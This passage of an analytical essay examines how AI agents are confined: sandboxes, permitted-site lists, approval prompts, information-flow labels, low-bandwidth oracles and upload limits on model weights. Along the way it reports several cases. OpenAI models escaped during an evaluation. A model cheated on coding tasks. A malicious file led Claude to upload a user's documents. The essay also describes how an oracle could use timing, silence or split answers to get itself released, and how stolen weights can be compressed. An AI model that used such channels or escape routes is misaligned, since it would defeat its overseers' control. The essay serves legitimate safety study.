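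On the other reading, the doctrine had always allowed agents of this sort. The November essay had already promised everyone a companion that would "get things done". In a December interview with Bloomberg (2025), Suleyman said it was highly likely that people would be buying their Christmas presents through autonomous agents within a year. His restrictions applied to superintelligence, which a small coding model is not. An agent that works only in one company's spreadsheets is even a fairly good example of a system that stays within its domain. Customers may want the restrictions too. Semafor pointed out when the team launched that businesses were asking Microsoft for automation they could control, not for superintelligence.

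The second reading fits Suleyman's words better, but it makes the promise much weaker. "Real restrictions on autonomy" could mean that a person approves every action, or that an agent stops after a week. Microsoft could sell either without breaking the promise. "Tool" is similarly vague. Karnofsky's tools left action to people, whereas Suleyman seems to mean anything that stays subordinate to human goals, which could include an agent running unattended overnight. If Microsoft published a maximum length for unattended work, or a list of actions that always need approval, outsiders could check whether it kept to those limits when a rival offered more autonomy.

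Microsoft takes containment seriously in public, but it moved into agents as soon as it was free to build its own models. The actual limit on it had been a clause in its contract with OpenAI, which it negotiated away. The case doesn't show that competition led Microsoft to break a promise.

### Delays and restrictions

Developers have sometimes withheld access. Anthropic, for example, at first considered its powerful model Mythos too dangerous to release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Solakuti reports that two months before the June 2026 release, Anthropic had no plans to make the model widely available because it was so good at breaking into computer systems.

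In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version with safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. It has kept this division in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions explains that Fable and Mythos are one model with different levels of safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biology can apply for Mythos.

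Governments have also imposed limits. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls days after the June release to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* covers both episodes. These measures restricted who could use the models and lasted weeks.

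Fable 5 returned with an extra filter for cybersecurity requests, which also catches some harmless ones and passes them to a weaker model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the filter lowered the model's score on a software engineering test by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Anthropic had made its best product noticeably worse at one of the main things people buy it for, which a simple account of competition would not predict. But Fable 5 still came top of that test, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. A developer with a lead of only a few points would have lost first place by adding such a filter.

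Much of this widening of access would probably have happened without competition between developers. The ChatGPT of 2022 could have done very little with a mouse and keyboard, and even in October 2024, Anthropic's model completed only 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. As the models improved, access became worth paying for, and a monopolist would have wanted to sell it too. This history is therefore much stronger evidence for premise 4, that more value usually calls for wider outputs, than for premise 5, that competition is what makes developers widen them.

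Better safeguards partly explain why Anthropic widened access to Mythos. It changed its mind about a wide release once it had filters for the most dangerous requests, and it kept those filters when it lowered the price and improved the model. If competition alone had driven the decision, Anthropic would probably have weakened the filters by now. But the filters are aimed at people who misuse the model, and they do little about an agent that makes a mistake or cheats during a 30-hour job for an honest customer.

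A fall in the underlying risk is a less plausible explanation for the wider access. When Anthropic released computer use, it argued that it was better to introduce such access while models were still fairly weak, so that people could deal with safety problems before the stakes rose. That was reasonable in 2024, but the argument weakens as models improve, and access has kept growing. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting this behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its November models remains low, though he objects to its decision that they had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. A risk that remains low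 could justify keeping the access agents already have, but it doesn't explain why developers keep adding more.

That leaves some room for competition to matter, mostly in how fast developers move. Suleyman's admission is good evidence that they feel competitive pressure, and so is a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on 30 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI could adopt such limits alone, so the wish for an agreement suggests that it thinks it would lose too much by doing so.

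The proposal would limit models' ability but not their access. It suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers yes-or-no questions for one doctor or adjusts every dose in the hospital overnight. Labs could stay within every such limit and keep connecting their models to more of the world.

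## What confinement costs in working systems

Developers who connect an agent to more of the world also restrict what it can do there. They run it on isolated machines, limit it to a list of approved sites, give it only the permissions its task needs, and ask people to approve its actions. Each measure makes the agent less useful, though how much less depends a good deal on the engineering.

### Isolated machines

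Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three degrees of isolation. The Claude chatbot runs code in a container, a closed-off environment on Anthropic's servers that disappears after the session. Claude can do little damage there, but it also can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace from one day to the next.

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer because a coding agent isn't very useful if it can't reach the user's files and programs. Its sandbox lets it read files and change those in its workspace, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with network access could send out private files, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

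Claude Cowork does office work for people who may not understand the commands it runs, so Anthropic gave it the strictest isolation of the three. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could access little besides the folder the user had chosen. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Some add-on tools couldn't reach the databases they needed on the user's computer, and customers' security teams couldn't use their software to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic has since moved the add-on tools and the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, so only the code that the agent runs is still inside. It says that moving the main program had minimal impact on security.

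Stronger isolation also needs more hardware. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One server can hold up to 3,200 containers, which share the core of its operating system, but only 800 small virtual machines, which don't. DeepSeek therefore uses containers for most programming tasks and saves virtual machines for those that need them, such as security work.

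### Connections for training

AlphaGo could learn Go by playing against itself on a sealed computer. Agents learning to program need more, because real software depends on packages that other people have written and put online. A developer can install some packages beforehand, but DeepSeek's tasks differ so much in what they need that few of its prepared environments get much reuse.

DeepSeek grants network access separately for each task. Whoever sets up a task lists the sites that its sandbox may contact, and the system rejects all other traffic. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the sandbox can reach PyPI, a public collection of Python packages, but not NPM, its counterpart for JavaScript. The list can change during a task, so a sandbox could have a connection while it installs software and lose it before the agent starts on the problem. This approach keeps the agent almost as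 useful, but somebody has to work out what each task needs, and the system starts about three million sandboxes a day.

Even a short list of permitted services leaves an output channel. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they got out through a service OpenAI provided so that models could install software. Tightening such arrangements slows research. OpenAI (2026) introduced stricter controls at once, "at the cost of research velocity". Five weeks later it reported significant costs and delays, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.

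### Permitted sites and minimal permissions

Operators can easily misjudge how much a list of permitted sites allows. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. Outsiders then showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account. The sandbox had worked as designed, since the documents went to a permitted address. Anthropic concluded that listing a site is a "capability grant", because it permits everything that anyone can do there. The company now lets requests through to its servers only if they carry the session's own credentials, which doesn't hinder honest users. But it can't do this for every site, and Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

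Permissions can limit what an agent may read or change. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent based on GPT-5.1 had five tools, including one that ran any command on the computer. One task required only reading and writing files, but the agent went beyond what the task needed in four of ten runs. An operator could have removed the command tool for that task without losing anything.

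Other tasks need the powerful tool. A coding agent has to run commands to test its code, and Goel warns that narrow permissions can complicate people's work. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) surveyed open-source assistants that work across a user's files, email and calendar. They found that the security-minded versions usually offered fewer features, and say an agent's usefulness is closely tied to how many features it supports. But narrow permissions can also make an agent more useful overall, because its owner will trust it in more places. Anthropic gives the example that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if it can read a database but not change it.

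### Approval prompts

Asking a person to approve every action takes the most time. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user who has to keep approving actions can't start a large task and walk away. The approval step is meant to let the user catch dangerous actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since nearly all the commands may have been harmless. The same users are capable of saying no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them.

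A better test is whether people stop a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and the firm replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a separate AI system that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

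The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the classifier the default. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would catch only about 41%. Goel rates human approval highest for security and lowest for autonomy. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, many users give up autonomy without getting that security.

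Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of prompts that interrupt the user by 84%. Stricter limits on what the agent could reach made it more useful, because people no longer had to watch it so closely. The classifier removes most of the remaining prompts. Business customers who use it submit about 25% more batches of finished code, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

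Replacing people with a classifier has its own risks. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the classifier let 17% of the actions through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Many users have stopped doing so, with or without a classifier, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

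### Labels that follow the data

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant needs to read confidential email and write to outside suppliers. A sandbox can block either activity, but if it allows both, it can't keep the contents of the email out of the messages to suppliers. Information-flow control is meant to do this by labelling data according to its sensitivity and blocking actions that would send it somewhere its label forbids.

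*SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record how secret something is, from integrity labels, which record how far to trust it. Integrity labels can, for example, prevent text from an unknown website from triggering a payment. Both kinds work in much the same way, but the drawback is easier to see with confidentiality labels.

The central rule is that mixed data takes the higher label. If *x* and *y* have labels L(*x*) and L(*y*), then anything made from both has the label

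L(*x* with *y*) = max(L(*x*), L(*y*)).

An agent mixes everything it reads in its context, the text from which the model produces its next words. The context therefore takes the highest label of anything in it, and so does whatever the agent writes. With just two labels, the assistant's morning might go like this:

| What the assistant does | Label of what it reads | Its own label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
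| Reads a caterer's menu | Public | Public |
| Orders coffee from the caterer by email | – | Public, so the message goes out |
| Reads one email about planned redundancies | Confidential | Confidential |
| Reads the menu again | Public | Confidential |
| Orders sandwiches from the caterer by email | – | Confidential, so the system blocks the message |

The sandwich order contains nothing about redundancies, but the system can't verify that the email had no effect on the order. In an ordinary program, each instruction specifies which values go into a result. A language model can draw on its whole context for every word, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels precisely through such a model an open challenge. A cautious system therefore treats everything the agent writes as affected by everything it has read.

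Real systems often use a list of permitted readers as the label. If only the director and the head of personnel may read the redundancy email, then once the assistant has read it, only those two may receive anything it writes. Each new document it reads can shorten the list but never lengthen it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that further reading can never unblock a message stopped this way. The hospital could start a new session with an empty context, but the assistant would then also forget the harmless things it had learned.

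Researchers have found ways to block less. Kravchenko and colleagues describe FIDES, which can hide a sensitive value from the model that plans the work, keeping the planner's label low. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a method that identifies the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates it from a restricted context. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each piece of text influenced each later one, then has a language model decide whether to allow the action. The last two methods can let the sandwich order through, but they rely on estimates of influence, and an estimate that is too low could let a secret out.

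### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, one agent's label can spread to the others. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this to see how much a better arrangement of the agents would help. For their main comparison, they generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls (single actions such as a search or a database query) divided among five agents. They marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent permanently received the high label if it made a sensitive call or received information from an agent that already had that label.

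They measured the loss of usefulness as

loss = tool calls that introduce the high label or run under it / all tool calls.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, so they also calculated an excess. This is the loss in a given layout minus the loss in an ideal one, where agents that need each other's results have direct links and there are no other links. With four sensitive calls, the results were roughly these:

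| Layout | How information travels | Excess loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one central agent | 5 |
| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | 4 |
| Ring | From neighbour to neighbour | 3 |

The star did worst because its central agent picks up the high label as soon as it passes on something sensitive, and then gives that label to every agent it sends information to. A mesh, in which every agent links directly to every other, did as well as the ideal layout.

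Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96, so denser layouts almost always lost less. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much less, and the layout made a fairly small difference. Four of the 20 calls are sensitive, which makes the loss at least 20% in any layout, and even the star lost only about 5 points more than the ideal layout.

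Gregory and colleagues also found that spreading the work over more agents reduced the loss, since each agent keeps a separate context. But more agents can mean many more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also reduced the loss. Design alone could not remove it, because labels still spread in the ideal layout.

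The simulation didn't run a language model, and its tasks were random patterns of steps without content. Its measure of usefulness is also only a proxy, because it counts every call made under a high label, even if no rule would have blocked it. A hospital agent that reads one patient's file and then another's makes both calls under a high label, and may be doing what the hospital wants. A loss of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the work fails. The study gives good reasons to expect labels to spread, but a hospital can't use the results to estimate how much work it would lose.

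### Reopening the channel

The sandwich order can go out if somebody lowers its label. This step, called declassification, deliberately reopens a channel that the labels had closed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may have legitimate reasons to release selected sensitive information. For example, a hospital's billing assistant has to tell insurers what treatment a patient received. Labels that blocked this would keep the treatment secret, but the assistant couldn't do the billing.

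Designers try to keep releases narrow. *Agent libOS* notes that release policies can specify what information goes out, who may release it, and where and when. Its system approves one release at a time, for exact content and a named recipient, but cannot control what the recipient does next. Kravchenko and colleagues' system also approves single messages, and the agent's label stays high afterwards. The agent can also send a disposable copy of itself to read sensitive material and report back in a fixed format. The main agent's label then stays low, though the agent may need fresh approval to send the report to anyone else.

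A person or a program still has to approve each release. If a person does it, the problems with approval prompts return. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the decision to a separate language model, which sees only the protected records and the proposed message and allows the release if their meanings are unrelated. That model would presumably allow the sandwich order whether it was for eleven sandwiches or twelve. But if the number depended on the redundancy email, the order would reveal something about the email, much as Lampson's program could hide data in its bill.

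Kravchenko and colleagues' system guarantees that every exception is authorised and recorded, but not that outsiders learn nothing about the secret. In their own tests, it scored between 64.2% and 91% for usefulness, and they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. That is a fairly good result for a method that can otherwise leave an assistant unable to do simple tasks, such as ordering lunch.

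### A fixed law or poor engineering

Gregory and colleagues separate the loss that a task imposes from the excess that a poor design adds, and this distinction also helps with the other measures. Much of the excess comes from poor engineering. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source agents and found that all of them fed trusted and untrusted data into the same context. They argue that well-known techniques from operating systems could fix many of the weaknesses, although some of the agents' capabilities are insecure by design. Anthropic's repair to Cowork and its sandbox for Claude Code both improved security without making the products noticeably less useful.

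The loss that comes from the task itself is harder to remove. Better tracking might show that the sandwich order had nothing to do with the redundancies, but it couldn't help the billing assistant, whose job is to send out confidential information. An agent that installs packages also needs a way to get them. Engineers can narrow these channels and check what passes through them, but the systems couldn't do their work if the channels were closed.

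Making confinement less burdensome doesn't necessarily reduce agents' influence, because developers can respond by giving them more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. Good engineering can often make an agent both safer and more useful for a fixed task, but developers keep giving agents new tasks, which may require additional channels.

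## Answers of only a few bits

Suppose a hospital has 32 compounds that might treat a disease and can afford to test only one this year. It could ask its AI system for a number from 1 to 32. The answer would carry five bits, too few for an argument, a plan or flattery. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle, one that must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance.

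### Choosing from a list

The operators first write the list of permitted answers, L, and leave out anything that might lead people to release the oracle. For free-text answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to estimate that length for a superhuman system, so a list of options that people already understand is more practical.

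The oracle then earns a reward that depends on its answer and on what happens next. In one example, L is a list of companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the coming week. If *o* is the company that the oracle names, *r*(*o*) is that company's rank at the end of the week and |L| is the number of companies, the reward is

R(*o*) = (|L| − *r*(*o*)) / (|L| − 1).

The best company earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. On a list of five, third place earns 0.5.

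An oracle's reward for answering a question must not depend on its later answers. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together get it released.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one always has readers, so it can benefit from a self-fulfilling prediction. To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one.

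For example, suppose that without a recommendation from the oracle, share A would rise 5% this week and share B 4%, and that a recommendation adds half a point to either. Naming B would lift it only to 4.5%, so A is still the right answer. If a recommendation adds three points instead, naming B lifts it to 7%, ahead of A. Either answer would then be scored as correct, so the oracle in effect decides which share rises more.

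Some answers are hard to grade even after the fact. If the oracle recommends one research project from a list, nobody knows how the others would have gone. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. The judges may rely on their impressions, so people can ask about qualities they recognise but can't define. But the oracle then earns the most reward by picking projects that impress the judges, which may not be the ones that work.

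### A limit on the harm

Operators can't vet every entry on a long list, but some simple arithmetic limits how dangerous the oracle's choice can be.

An answer of *k* bits is one of N = 2^*k* possible answers. Let *h*₁ be the probability that the first of them leads to harm, *h*₂ the probability for the second, and so on. If the operators ignored the oracle and drew an answer at random, the probability of harm would be the average:

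*p* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_N) / N.

None of these probabilities is negative, so the largest cannot exceed their sum, which is N × *p*. Therefore

probability of harm from the worst answer ≤ 2^*k* × *p*.

The oracle's choice is at most 2^*k* times as dangerous as a random one, however intelligent or malicious the oracle is. If a random answer leads to harm one time in a million, the limits on the chance that the oracle's choice leads to harm are as follows.

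| Bits in the answer | Possible answers | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No limit, since the bound is above 1 |
| 100 | About 10^30 | No limit |

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, proved a similar result for a system that acts instead of answering questions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which picks at random from, for example, the best 10% of the actions a person might take. On average, it does at most 10 times as much harm as picking at random from all of those actions, or at most 100 times as much if it picks from the best 1%.

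The limit depends on *p*, which is not always small. Random text is nearly always harmless because it is gibberish. But if the list contains 1,024 untested drugs, *p* is the chance that a drug picked at random will kill somebody, which could be higher. A sensible rule is for operators to list only options they would be willing to pick at random. They also have to estimate *p*, and if their estimate is ten times too low, their limit will be too.

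Computer scientists use almost the same calculation in quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program reveals about a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed judging a leak by how much it raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. An output of *k* bits can multiply that chance by at most 2^*k*. If a safe has a million equally likely combinations, ten bits of help can raise a thief's chance of opening it in one try from one in a million to at most about one in a thousand. In the oracle's case, the harmful outcome corresponds to opening the safe, and the oracle's answer supplies the ten bits.

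Smith's measure is better than an average for this purpose. Suppose one program prints all of an 80-bit secret one time in eight and otherwise prints nothing useful, while another always prints the secret's last ten bits. Both leak about ten bits on average, but a thief with one guess succeeds at least one time in eight against the first and about one time in 10^21 against the second. The general reason, according to Bultan (2021) in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, is that people judging a program's security may care more about the worst case than about the average.

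The same problem affects attempts to extend the limit to free text. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, an online post, proposes running a powerful model alongside a weaker, trusted one and limiting how far the combined output can depart, on average, from what the weaker model would write. A commenter objected that if the trusted model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing somebody, the penalty for doing so would be only the logarithm of a trillion, which is about 40 bits. A limit of 40 bits would therefore permit the stabbing. The post concedes that security measures which work against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one.

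### Counting every signal

The bits in separate answers add up. If a hospital asks one yes-or-no question a day, and a random series of answers would lead to harm one time in a million, the limit becomes useless on the twentieth day, because twenty answers can form about a million different series.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from 32 messages that are safe alone, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If one combination would get both oracles released, each oracle could gain by supplying its half.

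The solution is to check the first answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. A hospital with 1,024 compounds, only one of which works, could divide them into 32 batches of 32. It would ask the first oracle which batch contains the right compound, test a mixture of that batch in the laboratory, and then ask a second oracle which of the 32 compounds it is. The two answers can still form just as many messages, but the first oracle has already earned its reward for a correct answer, so it has nothing to gain from contributing to a harmful message.

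Some questions can't be divided this way. If an oracle supplies the first half of a safe's combination, nobody can test it until they have the second half, so the oracle could give any answer.

Declining to answer is also a signal. An oracle that can reply "yes", "no" or not at all can send about 3.5 billion different sequences over 20 questions, compared with about a million if it must always reply "yes" or "no". Operators have to count silence, crashes and error messages among its possible answers.

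The timing of an answer can carry more information than the answer itself. If the oracle can give either of two answers at any of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, it can send 7,200 different messages, or nearly 13 bits. This is a version of Lampson's covert channel. The operators can close it by releasing every answer at a fixed time, such as noon, and recording a blank if the oracle hasn't finished by then.

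A simple program also has to convert the output into an entry on the list before anyone sees it, because a person who opens a file to check that it contains only "yes" will also read whatever else is in it.

### What one bit can decide

The number of bits in an oracle's answer limits how many outcomes it can select between, but not how much each outcome matters. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* gives the example of a doctor who asks which of two drugs a sick person should take. One bit is enough to answer, and if it is wrong the patient may die. One bit can also decide whether a drug trial goes ahead, which could affect millions of patients, or whether a government believes its enemy is about to attack.

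The arithmetic covers such cases but provides no protection in them. Suppose a government would go to war if the oracle answered "yes" and stay at peace if it answered "no". Choosing the answer by coin toss would start the war half the time, so *p* is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1. Cutting the oracle's answer from ten pages to one word doesn't make the worst answer any less dangerous here.

The restriction works much better against harms that need a lot of information, such as persuasion. Even the short messages that human debaters wrote in the contest with AI ran to some 300 characters each. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, calculate that a single token can carry up to about 17 bits. A ten-bit answer therefore carries less information than one freely chosen token can. It is hard to see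 how an AI could use so little information to persuade its operators to release it, unless they had already decided how they would act on each answer.

An honest answer can still help a malicious user, who might ask which of 32 poisons is hardest to detect. Limiting the number of bits in the answer doesn't restrict which questions users can ask.

### The Orange Book

The US government set numerical limits on narrow channels long before anyone proposed such limits for oracles. The Department of Defense (1985) published criteria for evaluating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book, with a section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. This section covers hidden paths, like those Lampson described, through which a program could leak classified data.

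The guideline gives three rates:

| Rate of the hidden channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record its use, where possible |

The highest figure came from the speed of many computer terminals, about 100 bits per second. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal could display them.

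The guideline doesn't require anyone to close every channel, because the methods that narrow a channel often slow the machine for its legitimate users. Some channels are built so deeply into a system's design that removing them could be very expensive, and it is cheaper to record their use and deal with any leaks. Lampson had described the same tradeoff twelve years earlier, and the government quantified it in the guideline.

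These rates do little to protect a small secret. The American encryption standard of the time used 56-bit keys, so a channel at the acceptable rate could leak a key in under a minute. The rates would be far too high for an oracle. At one bit per second, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm at random uses up the 2^*k* limit in 20 seconds.

### Keeping model weights in

A limit on the rate of data works much better when the secret is very large. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that weights take up far more space than most other secrets, such as emails or source code.

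A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending one over a line that carries one megabit (a million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. This limit holds even if thieves control every computer inside the data centre, as long as they can't tamper with the line or carry the data out by hand.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025, along with more than 100 other security measures. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's systems can block unusual flows of outgoing data when they detect them. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the model weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

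Customers' answers leave the data centre too. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026), a post by Rinberg's team, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day and that a leading model takes up roughly a terabyte. A connection with enough capacity for that text could carry the whole model out in about a day. To make the theft take 93 days, the company would have to compress its customers' answers to about 1% of their size.

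Redwood proposes keeping a copy of a weaker model on each side of the line. The weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one writes, so the inner computers only have to send the parts it would get wrong. Rinberg and colleagues used this kind of method to compress chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing anything. When they first had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, answers to mathematics and programming problems shrank to about 3% of their original size. On the post's estimates, these figures would stretch one day to about ten days and a month, respectively.

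Thieves can also compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size. After further training to repair it, the model lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard test. They assume that defenders have a fixed chance of catching the thieves each day. If that chance is 1%, thieves who need 93 days succeed 39% of the time. Compressing the weights sixteenfold cuts the time needed to about six days and raises the success rate to 94%.

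The Redwood post gave a roughly 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. It also warned that intruders who couldn't take the model away might still use it where it was.

Upload limits can work for weights because part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so the minimum a thief has to take is very large. Persuasion has no such minimum. In the contest with human debaters, the AI's messages averaged about 14,000 bits, and a one-megabit line could carry more than 500 million of them in the 93 days it takes to carry a terabyte. The post on text compression says that its methods secure weights but don't stop a user from making a dangerous query.

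### Which questions survive

A question suits a low-bandwidth oracle if people can list the possible answers and would be willing to pick one at random. They also need to be able to check afterwards whether the answer was right, and announcing it shouldn't change which answer is best. Many valuable questions meet these conditions. If exactly one of 1,024 compounds works, a laboratory that tests them in random order needs about 512 tests on average to find it, but only one test if it has a correct ten-bit answer. A mining company could similarly ask an oracle which site to drill first, and a mathematician could ask which of several conjectures to try to prove.

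However, these questions are hard to think of. Armstrong ran a contest for the best questions to ask an oracle, with a category for low-bandwidth ones. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work. That may well be the most useful thing to ask, but the answer could run to hundreds of pages.

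Rinberg and colleagues tested how much help a few bits can give when the person asking needs more than a choice from a list. A small Anthropic model, Haiku, took the role of the person, and a larger one, Opus, served as the oracle. Haiku attempted a problem, asked Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised its answer using the replies. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% in the easier sets and 7% to 38% in the harder ones.

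Most of this improvement came from giving Haiku a second look at its work, rather than from the ten bits it received. When Haiku answered its own questions instead, it did nearly as well on most of the eight sets and better on two. Opus's replies never added more than about nine percentage points, even though the researchers had shown Opus the correct answers. Asking 100 questions instead of ten produced only small and inconsistent gains.

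Haiku's questions were often about the wrong things. In one algebra problem, Haiku used them to check every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, and Opus confirmed each step. In programming problems, the questions were about style and missed the actual bug.

A small model that can't calculate the first five decimal places of √17 can still find them with 17 yes-or-no questions. There are 100,000 possibilities between 4 and 5, and each question can halve the range, starting with whether the number is above 4.5. Rinberg and colleagues also argue that no series of such questions would help, but that is too pessimistic. The method works because the possible answers are easy to put in order. A doctor with a puzzling patient or a programmer with a bug usually can't use it, because they don't know what the possibilities are.

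Rinberg and colleagues suggest getting text out of such a system by having the most capable model send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply for the user. A commenter on the text compression post proposes the same arrangement as a safeguard against a model with hidden harmful goals. The weaker, trusted model would write all the code, and the suspect model could hardly get it to insert a security hole by answering its questions. The 2^*k* limit supports this as long as there are few questions and the trusted model would rarely insert such a hole by chance. But the weaker model also writes any explanation the user reads, and it may be unable to work out why the answer is right.

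Explanations matter because people often can't act responsibly without them. If a hospital asks a superhuman medical system whether to withdraw a drug and it answers "yes", the hospital doesn't learn which patients are at risk or what to give them instead. It could ask about these too, but every answer uses up more bits. The hospital might trust the system because of its record on earlier questions, but a good record on easy questions is weak evidence that it will answer hard ones correctly.

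New designs take many more bits to specify. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60, so naming one takes about 200 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the 2^*k* limit no longer rules anything out once the answer reaches 20 bits. Nearly everything that developers now sell also needs long outputs. A coding agent, for example, could not do its job by choosing answers from a short list. Premise 4, that more value usually requires wider outputs, therefore still holds, with some valuable exceptions. A hospital that wants a new molecule has to let the system describe it, and then needs some other way to make sure that the molecule is safe.

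## Outputs that are checked before use

A hospital that gets a new molecule from an AI system can test it before any patient takes it. A verified output is one that people release only after a separate check shows that it meets a stated requirement. If the check is good, the answer can be as long as it needs to be, and nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. The quality of the available checks depends a great deal on the kind of work.

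### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who has forgotten the combination to a safe with a million settings needs about 500,000 tries on average to open it. If a stranger suggests a combination, one try shows whether it works, no matter who the stranger is.

Formal proofs have the same property. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules. If there are ten plausible moves at each step, a 50-step proof is one of 10^50 possible sequences, and finding it may take a brilliant idea. But a fairly simple program can check it by applying the rules 50 times.

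Writing such proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI systems can now translate proofs into formal language themselves, mostly in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. De Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians perhaps love it most because it lets them work with people they have never met. The computer's checks also let them use a proof by a machine they don't trust.

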